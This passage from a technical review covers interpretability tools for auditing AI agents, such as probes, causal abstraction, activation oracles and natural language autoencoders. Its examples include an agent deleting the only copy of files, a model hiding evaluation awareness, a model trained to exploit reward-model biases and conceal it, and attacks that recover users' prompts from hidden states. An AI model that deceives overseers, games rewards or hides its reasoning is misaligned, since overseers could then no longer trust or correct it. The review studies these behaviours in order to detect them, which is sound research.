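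When a probe from a chosen family V can extract information from a hidden state, that is evidence that the model has made the information easy to read, but later layers may not use it. The result also depends on V, and there is no agreed way to choose V. Linear probes are popular partly because the next layer also begins by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so it could probably read whatever a linear probe can. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters, but argue that the number of layers in a probe is not enough to define it.

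### Testing the probe on random labels

A probe with many adjustable weights can also score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it keeps in every sentence, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Since the labels reflect nothing about language, they attribute any success to the probe itself. A probe's selectivity is then

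selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that had similar accuracy.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Insertions succeed more often when the state comes from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor using a probe to look for injected instructions needs the same control. An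 agent usually encounters such instructions late in a session, after opening a web page, so a probe could seem to detect them when it has only learned to recognise late positions.

Control tasks have a weakness that follows from the information-theoretic argument. Hidden states almost always reveal the current word, and the word determines the random label, so the hidden states also contain the label. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. Selectivity therefore penalises a probe for memorising well, even though knowing a language requires a lot of memory.

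*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the total length of the message that someone with the hidden states would need to reconstruct all the labels. In one version, the message includes a description of the probe, so a probe that amounts to a long lookup table scores badly without the test needing random labels.

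*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. That is reasonable if "encode" means that a simple probe can extract the property from them. An auditor who wants to know why the agent deleted the accounts still has to find out whether the model used that information.

### Changing the hidden states

The direct way to find out is to remove the property and run the rest of the model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammatical properties in BERT. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property finds a direction w in the space of hidden states along which the two classes differ. If w has length one, then

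h′ = h − (w · h) w

is the same hidden state with that direction flattened to zero. The researcher trains a new probe on the result, removes the direction it finds, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. The model then finishes its computation from the altered hidden states. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score did not mean that BERT used the property to predict words.

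Any damage to the hidden states may change the output, so the method needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) summarises the full test for whether a model uses a property. The property must be present in the hidden states, and removing it must hurt the model's predictions more than removing the same amount of random information. Adding the property back explicitly should then restore most of the performance. The paper recommends newer removal methods that remove less of the other information.

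Our auditor could replay the session, remove the directions for "last copy" at some layer, and see whether the agent becomes more or less likely to delete the files. A change well beyond the random control would show that the model's behaviour depends on something in those directions, though this could be a related property, such as the importance of the files, if the two went together in the training sessions. If nothing changes, the model may not use the property, or it may also encode it in a form that linear probes miss. This test requires running the model, so stored hidden states are not enough. METR's investigators mostly could not run the model after the Hugging Face attack.

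### When any algorithm fits

Removing a property shows at most that it matters. To find out what role it plays, researchers use a more ambitious method called causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm for a task and test whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would.

In one standard task, a sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the other person. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the model on a sentence where the first person is the giver, takes the part of the hidden state thought to hold the variable, and inserts it into the run on the original sentence. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should change from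 "Juana" to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

The variable rarely has its own separate set of numbers in the hidden state. Researchers therefore train an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, to rewrite the hidden state in new coordinates. This map is usually a rotation. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹.

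In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then under four further assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different hidden states at every layer, that every possible answer has a hidden state at each layer that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

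Because the network is injective, each hidden state identifies its input, so φ can in effect look up the sentence, run the proposed algorithm on it and write the resulting variable into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, φ⁻¹ only has to return some hidden state from which the network gives the predicted answer, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. If "Juana gave" and "Kristi gave" led to the same hidden state, no map could separate them. As in the letter-counting probe, the map computes the variable, but the researcher credits the network with computing it.

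The injectivity theorem for trained models strengthens the argument. Nikolaou and colleagues call injectivity a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses, yet it is also a premise in the proof that one kind of causal analysis is uninformative. Both can be right, because injectivity means the hidden states preserve the input information. Missing information therefore cannot explain why an analysis fails, but success is also easy to achieve and so is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

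The experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested the giver algorithm on Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Those scores alone would suggest that even an untrained network keeps track of who gave what to whom.

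In a second task, a small network had to tell whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the fit dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network's intermediate results were harder to manipulate there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. However, the fit for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed near 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps still being too small.

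Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. Restricting φ to rotations avoids the trivial result, but it may miss properties that a model encodes non-linearly. More complex maps find those properties, but also many that are not there, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

### Linear maps and their parasites

Rotations were the best guide to what the Pythia models could do, since the rotations' accuracy rose during training roughly as the models' own did. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that staying with simple maps is not always a safe response to the dilemma.

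They looked for a rule that English does not have, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, g for the subject's gender (−1 masculine, +1 feminine) and n for the verb (−1 singular, +1 plural). For "The man next to the counter" the state is (−1, −1), and for "The woman next to the counter" it is (+1, −1). The model computes the verb from n alone. Now take the linear map

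u = g, v = n − g

which gives the man u = −1 and v = 0. If a researcher replaces his u with the woman's, which is +1, and converts back, the result is g = 1 and n = v + u = 1. The verb becomes plural, and it looks as though the model derives number from gender. The link exists only in the map, which has connected a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated one that steers the output. The paper calls such a link a parasite feature, and it found one for this invented rule in Pythia-1b. The maps in the experiments were rotations followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates.

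A parasite can also imitate a more plausible mechanism than the gender rule. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for the carried one. Researchers used a map of the same type to find a place where swapping that variable's value changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the hypothesis predicts. They then deleted the two dimensions that the map had used. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The small drop suggests that the model doesn't need those two dimensions to carry, but it doesn't prove that they were unused, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

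Their other check looks at the angle between the direction that separated the inputs and the direction that changed the output. In the parasitic cases, the two were at right angles. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, they could be lined up.

### Predicting new cases and mistakes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the 2025 theorem. They accept it and are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but they argue that not every such claim explains anything. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the system will do in untested situations. For example, an account of the algorithm a model uses to compare prices should still hold when the prices change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

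Results from the giver task support them. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The same map did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, so the new cases have to differ in kind from the training cases. Even a test on such cases may not detect a parasite, since a model's directions for gender and number presumably also work for new nouns.

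Geiger and colleagues also set three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. The last condition gives our auditor a way to distinguish the model's own count from the file list in its input. A probe that detects the model's count should be wrong when the model is, whereas one that detects the file list will output "last copy" whenever the list shows one copy, even in sessions where the model has miscounted.

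The auditor could therefore collect sessions in which the list shows one copy but the agent tells the user that a spare exists. If the probe outputs "spare copy" in those sessions, it is probably not relying on the list alone. It could still be detecting whatever caused the agent's mistake, such as a file name ending in "copy2", so the auditor would then change the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the agent corrects its count.

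## Testing whether an explanation of hidden states reports more than the input

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for. An auditor investigating the deleted accounts might not think to test whether the model had mistaken a file called "copy2" for a spare. A verbalizer, which describes hidden states in words, could mention the file name without being asked about it, but its description might be based only on input it had reconstructed from those states.

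### How verbalizers take in hidden states

Patchscopes, one of the simplest methods, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher gives the verbalizer an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is", replaces one of the verbalizer's hidden states with one from the target, and lets the verbalizer complete the sentence. With LatentQA tuning, researchers first train the verbalizer on examples that each contain a full record of hidden states, a question and the right answer. They know the answer because they gave the target an instruction, such as to bring up quantum mechanics.

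Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a verbalizer trained in a similar way on a wider mix of tasks. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how such an oracle takes in hidden states. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question. At an early layer, the software changes the oracle's own hidden state r at each placeholder to

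r + s · ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

where h is a hidden state from the target and s is a setting that is normally 1. Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the length of h and multiplying by ‖r‖ gives it the length of r, so the oracle receives only the direction of the target's hidden state, at a size its layers can handle. The developers add h to r because overwriting r made the numbers at these positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training.

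The oracle and the target are usually the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of weights added during fine-tuning. The oracle's adapter is trained on about a million examples. According to *Activation Oracles*, some of these are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. In others, the oracle receives a hidden state and must predict the text before or after it. Predicting the earlier text is inversion, so part of the training directly teaches the oracle to recover its target's input.

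Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic released in May 2026, need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the hidden state from it. Training reduces the average of

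‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every explanation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its error. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with a low reconstruction error more likely. An untrained copy writes nonsense about hidden states, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each hidden state. This stage brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

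This objective does not favour facts about the model over facts about its input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's earlier layers, so an explanation that repeated the input word for word should also let it rebuild the hidden state well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations that quoted whole sentences. They argue that complete copying is impossible because the training contexts were longer than the explanations, but an explanation could still copy all of a prompt as short as "Delete the old backups".

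### Recovering the text and answering from it

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. An oracle can decode the words near a hidden state and paraphrase them, so its answer may be right without reporting anything about the target's processing. They found that this explained many of the oracles' apparent successes. They also note that the oracle, as a capable language model, can sometimes answer from its own knowledge rather than from the hidden state.

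A verbalizer may recover the input from the hidden states and reason from that text, and so report nothing about the model. This text-inversion confound is hard to rule out because different inputs almost always produce different hidden states, so the hidden states almost always contain enough information to identify the input.

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers needed hidden states. They used a benchmark from earlier papers on verbalizers. Each input in the benchmark names a subject, and the question asks for a related fact, such as the currency of the United States. A verbalizer normally receives the target model's hidden states and the question. In the text-only baseline, the same kind of model received the input text instead of the hidden states.

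They also built a baseline that performs text inversion openly. A separate model, which they had trained on 8.8 million passages, rebuilt the input from a full record at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B then answered the question from the rebuilt text. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama:

| Question | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only | Invert, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
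| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the hidden states gave the tuned verbalizer no advantage. With Ministral, another eight-billion-parameter model, the text-only baseline averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the tuned verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

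The tuned verbalizer significantly outperformed the text-only baseline on both athlete questions for Llama. Part of this lead could come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues note that this favours a verbalizer trained to be brief over a chat model that starts with a preamble. In their layer 15 results, the tuned verbalizer scores higher than inversion on position (0.68 to 0.58) and sport (0.83 to 0.76), although they state that inversion always wins when both methods use a single layer.

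Patchscopes receives only one hidden state, but the standard scoring is lenient. The researchers insert the hidden state into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and count a response as correct if any attempt contains the right answer. With one attempt from layer 15, Patchscopes' average score was below 0.10. Inverting the same hidden state and answering from the rebuilt text scored about 0.3.

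These results don't prove that the tuned verbalizer was reconstructing the input text from the hidden states. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, so both had learned the same facts about currencies and athletes. On any benchmark of shared facts, a verbalizer that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would give the same answers as one that recovered the question and answered it from its own knowledge.

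### When the target and the verbalizer know different facts

Li and colleagues therefore trained the target model on facts that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people with attributes such as a home country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies and on interviews with them. In one version, where the facts fitted what the names suggest, the tuned verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, although the text-only model reached 36% by guessing from the name.

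When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, the researchers made up the countries, foods and sports as well as the people, and every method scored zero.

They then trained the verbalizer on made-up facts of this kind and used it on two targets, one that had learned such facts and one that had not. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it scored 0.24 on the first target and 0.27 on the second. A faithful verbalizer should have scored close to zero on the second, which had not learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing from the list would score at least 0.10 on either target. It is harder to explain why the verbalizer scored no lower on the second target, unless it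 was supplying answers from its own training.

The verbalizer's failure may partly reflect how hard the facts were to extract by any method, since a linear probe trained on the informed target's hidden states averaged only 0.25. The result therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer would miss facts that hidden states encode more strongly.

Auditors can't avoid shared knowledge by choosing a verbalizer from another model family, at least with the methods that Li and colleagues tried. Ministral, when trained to describe Llama's hidden states, scored between 0 and 0.20 on the original six questions, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama verbalizer. The verbalizer has to be closely related to the target, so the two models share most of their knowledge.

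### Secret words

Torrielli and colleagues report a test that text inversion cannot pass. Researchers fine-tuned twenty copies of a chat model, each to give hints about one secret word without naming it. A copy then received a message such as "Hint me". The oracle received the copy's hidden states at the last ten positions of that message and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"

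The message doesn't contain the word, so an oracle that perfectly reconstructed the message and answered from it would be wrong. Without the hidden states, the oracle would get the same input for all twenty copies and could be right at most one time in twenty. Four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the word in 22% to 43% of 6,000 trials when they answered freely. When the researchers scored each of the twenty words as a possible answer and took the most likely one, the oracles were right 53% to 65% of the time.

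This is privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense. The fact was in neither the text nor the oracle's training, so the oracle must have obtained it from the target's hidden states. The case is also favourable, because the words are ordinary English that the oracle already knows and much of each target's fine-tuning centred on a single word. The invented biographies, by contrast, spread many facts over many people, and a model's private count of backup copies might leave a trace as faint as theirs.

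### What Claude Opus 4.6 did not state

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried its autoencoders on early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model later replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

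Someone reading only the text would have had little reason to predict Russian in one English conversation and Korean in another. The explanations also led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the best-known result, which concerns evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model has recognised a test. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grader look for statements that the situation was a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation contained such a statement. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.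 The rates were 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for real conversations.

Text inversion could produce much of this pattern. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, and one flagged explanation described its text as "Consistent with swebench task format". A verbalizer that recovered the prompt and recognised the benchmark from memory would write the same thing, and more often on benchmarks than on real conversations. The researchers also rewrote eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, which lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But rewriting changes the text as well as the hidden states, so this result doesn't show whether the explanations report more than the input.

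A third experiment comes closer. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. They then added this difference to the hidden states while the model worked on six evaluations. The prompts stayed the same, but the share of flagged transcripts rose on all six, and it fell when the researchers subtracted the difference instead. The verbalizer was therefore responding to something in the hidden states besides the prompt. However, the researchers had added that signal, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had it on its own in the flagged transcripts.

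Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that their verbalizer receives one hidden state at a time, so it has less chance to draw new inferences than a reader of the full transcript. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, fewer transcripts were flagged using the autoencoder than using the model's own writing, apparently because 50 random tokens from a long response mostly missed the passage that mentioned a test.

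### Checking explanations against other evidence

Another case from the same audit more closely resembles the deleted accounts. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and that this feature influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

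Autoencoders also allow a causal test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited explanation back into a hidden state. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the hidden state at the end of the formula. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's hidden state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

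A text-only reader could have written the original explanation, since the formula was in the prompt. But the experiment shows that the model's choice depended on the direction corresponding to those words. The behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers report that it does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The explanations also contain many false statements. For a two-line rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to use for judging individual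 claims.

All of these error patterns come from statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody knows how often statements about the model's processing are false, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much autoencoders help with a complete audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a bias against advising people to see a doctor.

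The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause of the target's odd behaviours, which was that the target had learned they were documented biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an autoencoder they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

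The researchers had trained the autoencoder on general text, but both halves started as copies of the misaligned model and so already contained what it had learned about the Oxford study. When an explanation mentioned the study, that information could have come from the target's hidden state or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor who wants to know what the target has learned may not care which, because what a copy contains is good evidence of what the original learned. The source matters more when the question is about one session. If a verbalizer reports that the agent knew the accounts were the only copy, the auditor needs that information to come from the session's hidden states.

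The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, but explanations from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through named only individual biases.

### Questions that the text cannot answer

Early results for activation oracles on safety questions were discouraging. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a March 2026 post on the research behind Jakkli and colleagues' paper, reports some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training and little use on others. The paper describes answers too vague to disprove, and made-up details stated with confidence when the researchers pressed for more.

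Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to the training questions. LatentQA's questions are about details of a prompt, which rewards an oracle for recovering the prompt or guessing. To replace them, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the studied model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that part. An example is which method the model is about to try.

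They measured the effect on AObench, a set of tests they designed to resist text inversion, where guessing scores zero. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using hidden states from five neighbouring layers, training on the model's own writing and strengthening the injection raised it to 0.435. Sonnet's judgement still determines which questions count as resistant to text inversion. A text-only model might predict the second part of the reasoning well, and asking it the same questions would test this.

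In one such comparison, the task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle given the hidden states of the last 50 tokens scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than the same base model reading the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 when given only the last token's hidden state. Bauer and colleagues accept that in many settings an auditor can reach the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

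They also found that some of the earlier failures came from the scoring. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it answered "No" to nearly everything. Yet the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from those without it, with an AUC of 0.83.

### Asking more than once

A simple way to reduce invented answers is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, and discard answers that vary. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers for each item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed, 19.4% of the items remained, and 94.3% of those were correct. Out of 1,000 items, the auditor would keep 194, about 183 of them correct, but would lose roughly 280 of the oracle's 466 correct answers.

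An oracle's stated confidence does not show whether its answer is right. When Torrielli and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, one oracle output 100 on nearly every trial. Another gave higher numbers, on average, when its answers were wrong. Agreement among twenty answers was far more informative. In one example, where the word was "blue", an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

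If the auditor can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works even better. For every oracle, the most confident half of these answers was right at least 90% of the time. Most of the wrong free answers had used generic words such as "secret" or "password" instead of naming a candidate. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues regard this as the hardest and most important case.

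Agreement among explanations does not rule out the text-inversion confound, because a verbalizer that recovers a file list and draws the obvious conclusion will do so every time.

### Blind spots from training

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training a verbalizer on the same material as its target, as the experiments with invented people suggest doing, can backfire. Bersia and Gaintseva made versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words, then trained an oracle on the hidden states of each version and another on those of the original model. For versions trained purely on the hinting game, the original model's oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a version with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a version with the same hidden word 35% of the time.

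These figures overstate how much information the oracles got from the hidden states alone, because many of those states came from the target's replies, and some replies contained clues that could let a reader guess the word. But the researchers tested all three kinds of oracle on the same replies, so the clues don't explain the drop to 35%.

A linear probe could still detect the word in the failing oracles' hidden states, and undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answers. The oracles may have failed because the word left its trace throughout the training data, so mentioning it was no more useful for one training question than for another. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports a similar failure, in which oracles rarely identified a planted quirk when their training started from a model that already had it.

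Anthropic's autoencoder also started from the misaligned model, but it revealed the planted motive in some audits. Its training objective may explain the difference, but it could still have similar blind spots. If every hidden state shares some feature, the reconstructor can learn to add it automatically, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. Bersia and Gaintseva's results favour training the verbalizer on a version of the model from before the suspected behaviour appeared, if the developer kept one.

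### Testing a claim about the deleted accounts

Suppose an autoencoder's explanation of the hidden state just before the deletion command contains the statement "the assistant has noticed that no other copy of these files exists". Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so reading them for the whole session is impractical if the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens, and it is sensible to choose a few positions near the command. The auditor can then test the statement in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

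The auditor first runs a text-only baseline, giving an ordinary instance of the model the transcript up to the command and asking what the assistant has noticed about other copies. If it also answers that there are none, the explanation has so far added nothing beyond the file list. The statement may still be true, and a single session can't show whether the explanation reports more than the input. The auditor should repeat the comparison over many sessions and score both methods against what the agent later writes about its backups. A verbalizer with privileged information should predict this better than the text-only baseline does.

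Next, the auditor inverts the same hidden state and has an ordinary model answer from the reconstructed text. If that text still contains the file list, the verbalizer could have used the list too. If the list is missing but the verbalizer is still right across many sessions, text inversion is a less likely explanation for its answers, though the verbalizer may be better at inversion than the auditor's tool. When a verbalizer takes in a full record of hidden states, token-by-token search can recover the exact input, and this check is then the same as the text-only baseline.

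The mismatched-knowledge test keeps the text the same and changes the target model. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on documents stating that the company mirrors its accounts folder every night, then questions the copy to confirm that it has learned this. The original and the copy process the same transcript, and the same verbalizer explains both sets of hidden states. If only the copy's explanation mentions another version of the files, the difference must come from the hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study this carefully. The verbalizer should not receive the new documents, since it could then mention the mirror from its own knowledge.

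To test whether the statement is stable, the auditor then generates ten explanations at the same token and more at neighbouring ones, and keeps the statement only if it recurs in most of them. The auditor can also have the verbalizer score fixed alternatives, such as "no other copy", "a spare copy exists" and "the assistant has not considered this". Without the last option, the question would imply that the model had counted the copies.

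To confirm a causal effect, the auditor changes "no other copy of these files exists" to "a spare copy of these files exists", runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the outputs to the hidden state during a replay. Random vectors of the same length serve as the control. The agent may still delete the files but now tell the user that a spare exists, when before it warned that there was none. In that case, the information about backups in the hidden state affected what the agent told the user but not whether it deleted the files.

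## Letting auditors use hidden states without exposing users' text

The auditor needs the session's hidden states to run these tests on the deleted accounts. Those states and the model's weights are enough to recover everything the model read. If the agent opened the payroll before it deleted the files, the auditor can read the payroll too. A provider that invites an outside audit therefore gives the auditor access to its users' text, unless it limits what the auditor can see or keep.

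### The auditor as an attacker

Dong and colleagues describe an attack by an auditor who secretly keeps the hidden states and uses them to reconstruct users' prompts. The auditor never contacts users or tampers with the model, so the provider would notice nothing unusual. The auditor has to know which layer the hidden states come from. Without the model's weights, the auditor also has to get hidden states for their own texts. An honest auditor needs the same information and access to train a probe, so the provider can't withhold them from attackers alone. Someone else could also steal the copy that an honest auditor stores.

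Hidden states can also expose users' text when there is no audit. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructs prompts from the hidden states that machines send each other when they run a model together. One of its attackers can make only a few queries and has no auxiliary data. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that some search systems compute the hidden states of sensitive documents in advance and keep them for reuse, so the documents stay exposed for as long as the system stores them.

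Some attackers can learn a user's text without seeing the model's internal values. Dong and colleagues cite an attack on servers that share a key-value cache among customers. Such a server replies faster if it has already processed the same opening text for another customer, so an attacker can send guesses and time the replies.

### Traits the user never stated

Hidden states can't contain more information about a user than the text they come from, but they can make some of it much easier to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders' explanations include traits, such as a user's gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the context. They add that a language model with the full text would probably also do well on their tests. The privacy risk is therefore not unique to hidden states, but an auditor looking for something else may come across these traits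 in the explanations.

The model's guess about a user can also be wrong. In the English conversation that an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the cues behind such guesses as subtle but spurious. The conversation involved suicide and self-harm, so an auditor would have seen a doubtful guess about someone's origins attached to a very private text. The Russian reply revealed the guess in this case, but a model could make the same guess and answer in English. The verbalizer can also introduce errors when it describes the guess.

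Suppose a user writes "I'm a nurse" early in a conversation, and the provider tries to redact this by deleting the hidden states of those tokens before sending the rest to an auditor. The later hidden states still depend on the deleted words, so a verbalizer might mention the user's job. The provider should remove the words from the text first and then compute new hidden states from what remains.

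### Adding noise

Dong and colleagues tested four ways of disturbing the computation so that hidden states reveal less. They used split inference with Llama-3 8B, where a user's device sends middle-layer hidden states to a server. They then used their trained inverter to try to reconstruct long mental-health questions from those states. They measured the damage to the model with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. They measured the attack's success by the similarity in meaning between the recovered and original texts, with 100 as the maximum.

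| Defence | Setting | What the inverter recovered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Token F1 88.8, similarity 97.3 | 0.65 |
| Quantized weights | 8 bits | Token F1 88.8, similarity 97.4 | 0.65 |
| Quantized weights | 4 bits | Token F1 88.6, similarity 97.2 | 0.62 |
| Dropout, which sets random numbers in the hidden states to zero | 70% or more of the numbers | Similarity still above 70 | Close to guessing |
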